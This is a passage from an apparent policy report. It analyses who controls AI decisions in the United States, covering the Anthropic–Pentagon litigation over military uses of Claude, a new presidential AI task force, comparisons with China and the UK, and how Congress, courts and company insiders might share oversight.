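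Such staff can help a chief executive who wants an excuse to refuse a deal, but they become a problem if he decides to settle. The available evidence does not show which happened at Anthropic.

Anthropic's leaders and the Pentagon's were each defending their own right to decide how the military uses Claude, so this was never mainly a dispute between softliners and hardliners. The judges had a power that neither side could revoke, but they were deciding whether the government could blacklist a supplier, not whether it should use AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

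The Pentagon's position can be defended on democratic grounds. Elected officials answer to voters for how the military behaves, whereas Anthropic's managers do not, and "all lawful purposes" leaves the limits to legislators. But legislators wrote most of the relevant law before such models existed, and the officials who want to use the models are also the first to interpret the law, often in secret. Congress could resolve the disagreement by writing rules on both uses into law. Of the ways to end the dispute, this comes closest to power-sharing, because the Pentagon could not waive the rules for itself and Anthropic would no longer be the one enforcing them.

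### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Anthropic's position strengthens the government's lead in AI. Catholic theologians supported it too, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Former officials risk less than serving ones, but their support shows that concern for national security doesn't always lead people to side with the Pentagon.

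Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* reports that on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. Such requests usually fail. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicts that this one will succeed, because the same court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling also make a rehearing more likely than usual. Until the court decides, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its work.

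### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The other leaders he named are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the group reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

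Trump had said the previous month that he would model the group on the Space Force, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Unlike the Space Force, which is a branch of the military, Clayton's group is a task force that must write a report. It has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do, so its deadline would be 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Under its charter, as described by the Wall Street Journal, the group must also review how the government learns of breaches and hacks, and recommend better responses "under existing authorities."

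That phrase matters more than the title because a task force that works within existing powers doesn't need a vote in Congress. Its opponents, unlike the scientists in 1945, have no bill to delay. The task force will deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and companies. They may be heard, but the announcement gives them no power to make or veto decisions, so this is at most liberalization.

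The biggest change was in who coordinates policy. The previous AI czar, David Sacks, was a Silicon Valley investor. Clayton oversees the country's intelligence agencies, calls AI a "national security issue" and opposes a pause because other countries would continue. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal. Trump did not name anyone from the Commerce Department, which houses the federal testing center, as a leader of the group, so the center seems to have no representative in the leadership, though it may still advise the group.

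Clayton's job alone does not make him a hardliner. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, from 2017 to 2020. The commission brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions in that time, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* He therefore has experience making companies disclose things they would rather keep private, and he could recommend mandatory reporting of AI incidents. The public might not see those reports, since an intelligence chief has the means and some good reasons to keep them secret.

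Sacks, who still advises the president, has supported the idea of a slowdown, which makes him softer than Clayton on speed. But he told company leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down, which would leave the decision entirely with them. Neither man has proposed giving an outsider a veto. An observer who saw only their disagreement about pace might mistake it for a disagreement about control.

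### China and the United Kingdom

Much less is visible in other countries. China's ministries and security services may well disagree about AI, but the party usually publishes only the position it has reached. Outsiders know Zhao Ziyang's side of the 1989 dispute partly from tapes he recorded in secret. A similar dispute over AI could be under way in Beijing now without any public sign, so the lack of reports about rival agencies is very weak evidence that they agree.

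The British government tests advanced AI models through its AI Security Institute. Britain has a free press and a parliament that can question ministers, so a serious dispute inside the government would be more likely to leak. But ministers are expected to defend joint decisions in public whatever they argued in private, and the security services say little about their work. Published policies rarely show which department was overruled.

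### Rivalry by design

A public dispute between the army and the ministries is often a sign that a dictatorship is in trouble, but public disputes between parts of the government may be routine in the United States. The Constitution divides power among Congress, the president and the courts so that each can check the others, and Congress has given overlapping duties to dozens of agencies. Two agencies can fight for years over who regulates something without either wanting to give anyone else a say.

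The losers of such a fight also have more options than Zhao did. An agency that loses inside the executive branch can look for allies on a congressional committee, and a company can sue, as Anthropic did. Elections can replace the president and, with him, most of the senior officials in the dispute. Because the people who control AI policy hold power only temporarily, the comparison with a junta fits governments much less closely than it fits AI companies.

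One objection is that these checks work only when people know what there is to check. Voters can't judge a secret program, and courts can't rule on it unless someone brings a case. After 1946, Americans still elected their presidents and legislators, but a few dozen people made most of the important decisions about atomic weapons, using information they were forbidden to share. If AI policy becomes similarly closed within an otherwise open state, the comparison with dictatorships will fit better than it does now.

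Civilian officials may help to close AI decision-making to others. An agency that gains responsibility for AI gets staff, money and access to the president, which give its leaders reasons to keep other agencies out. Those leaders may also believe that they understand the risks better than Congress does. By this report's definitions, a civilian who wants a testing agency to decide alone, with no appeal and no public reports, is a hardliner, while a general who wants Congress to set the rules for autonomous weapons is a softliner.

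### When officials and company insiders could open a decision

Officials who want to regulate AI and company insiders who want outside limits seem like natural allies, because the officials need people who know what the models can do and the insiders need someone with legal power. How such an alliance affects control depends heavily on what the officials need from people outside the executive branch.

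The War Department needed a law in 1945, so the scientists' allies in the Senate had something to withhold. The present administration mostly does not need new laws for AI. One exception is a single national standard in place of state laws, which some AI companies want. A president can pressure states or take them to court, but only Congress can reliably override their laws. Legislators could demand something in return, such as an agency able to stop a dangerous model, with public reports and a right of appeal to the courts. This would be a pact in which companies gave up some control in exchange for one set of rules, though nobody has agreed to one. It would be a bad deal for the public if Congress overrode the state laws before creating the agency.

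The choice of official also affects who hears the information. An employee who takes a worry about a model to an intelligence agency may get a quick response, but the agency can classify what she says, which may prevent her from repeating it to anyone else. A state attorney general has less technical expertise but can put evidence in a public complaint. A congressional committee can hold either open or closed hearings.

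Secrecy is sometimes justified. A Manhattan Project physicist passed information to Soviet agents, and the details of a model that can break into computer networks could help people misuse it. But officials can keep a method secret and still publish that a model failed a test, how serious the failure was and what the company did about it. Legislators need those facts, but rarely the method, to decide whether to intervene.

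The scientists of 1945 could also explain their field to senators who knew almost nothing about it, at a time when the public admired them and the Army needed their goodwill. Today's AI researchers only partly share this advantage. They may have influenced some state bills through their employers, but they face much better-funded opponents, and the firings at OpenAI have made it riskier to talk to outsiders. Officials who want their help could start by making those conversations legal and safe, and by requiring in any new law that the agency report its findings to Congress as well as to the president.
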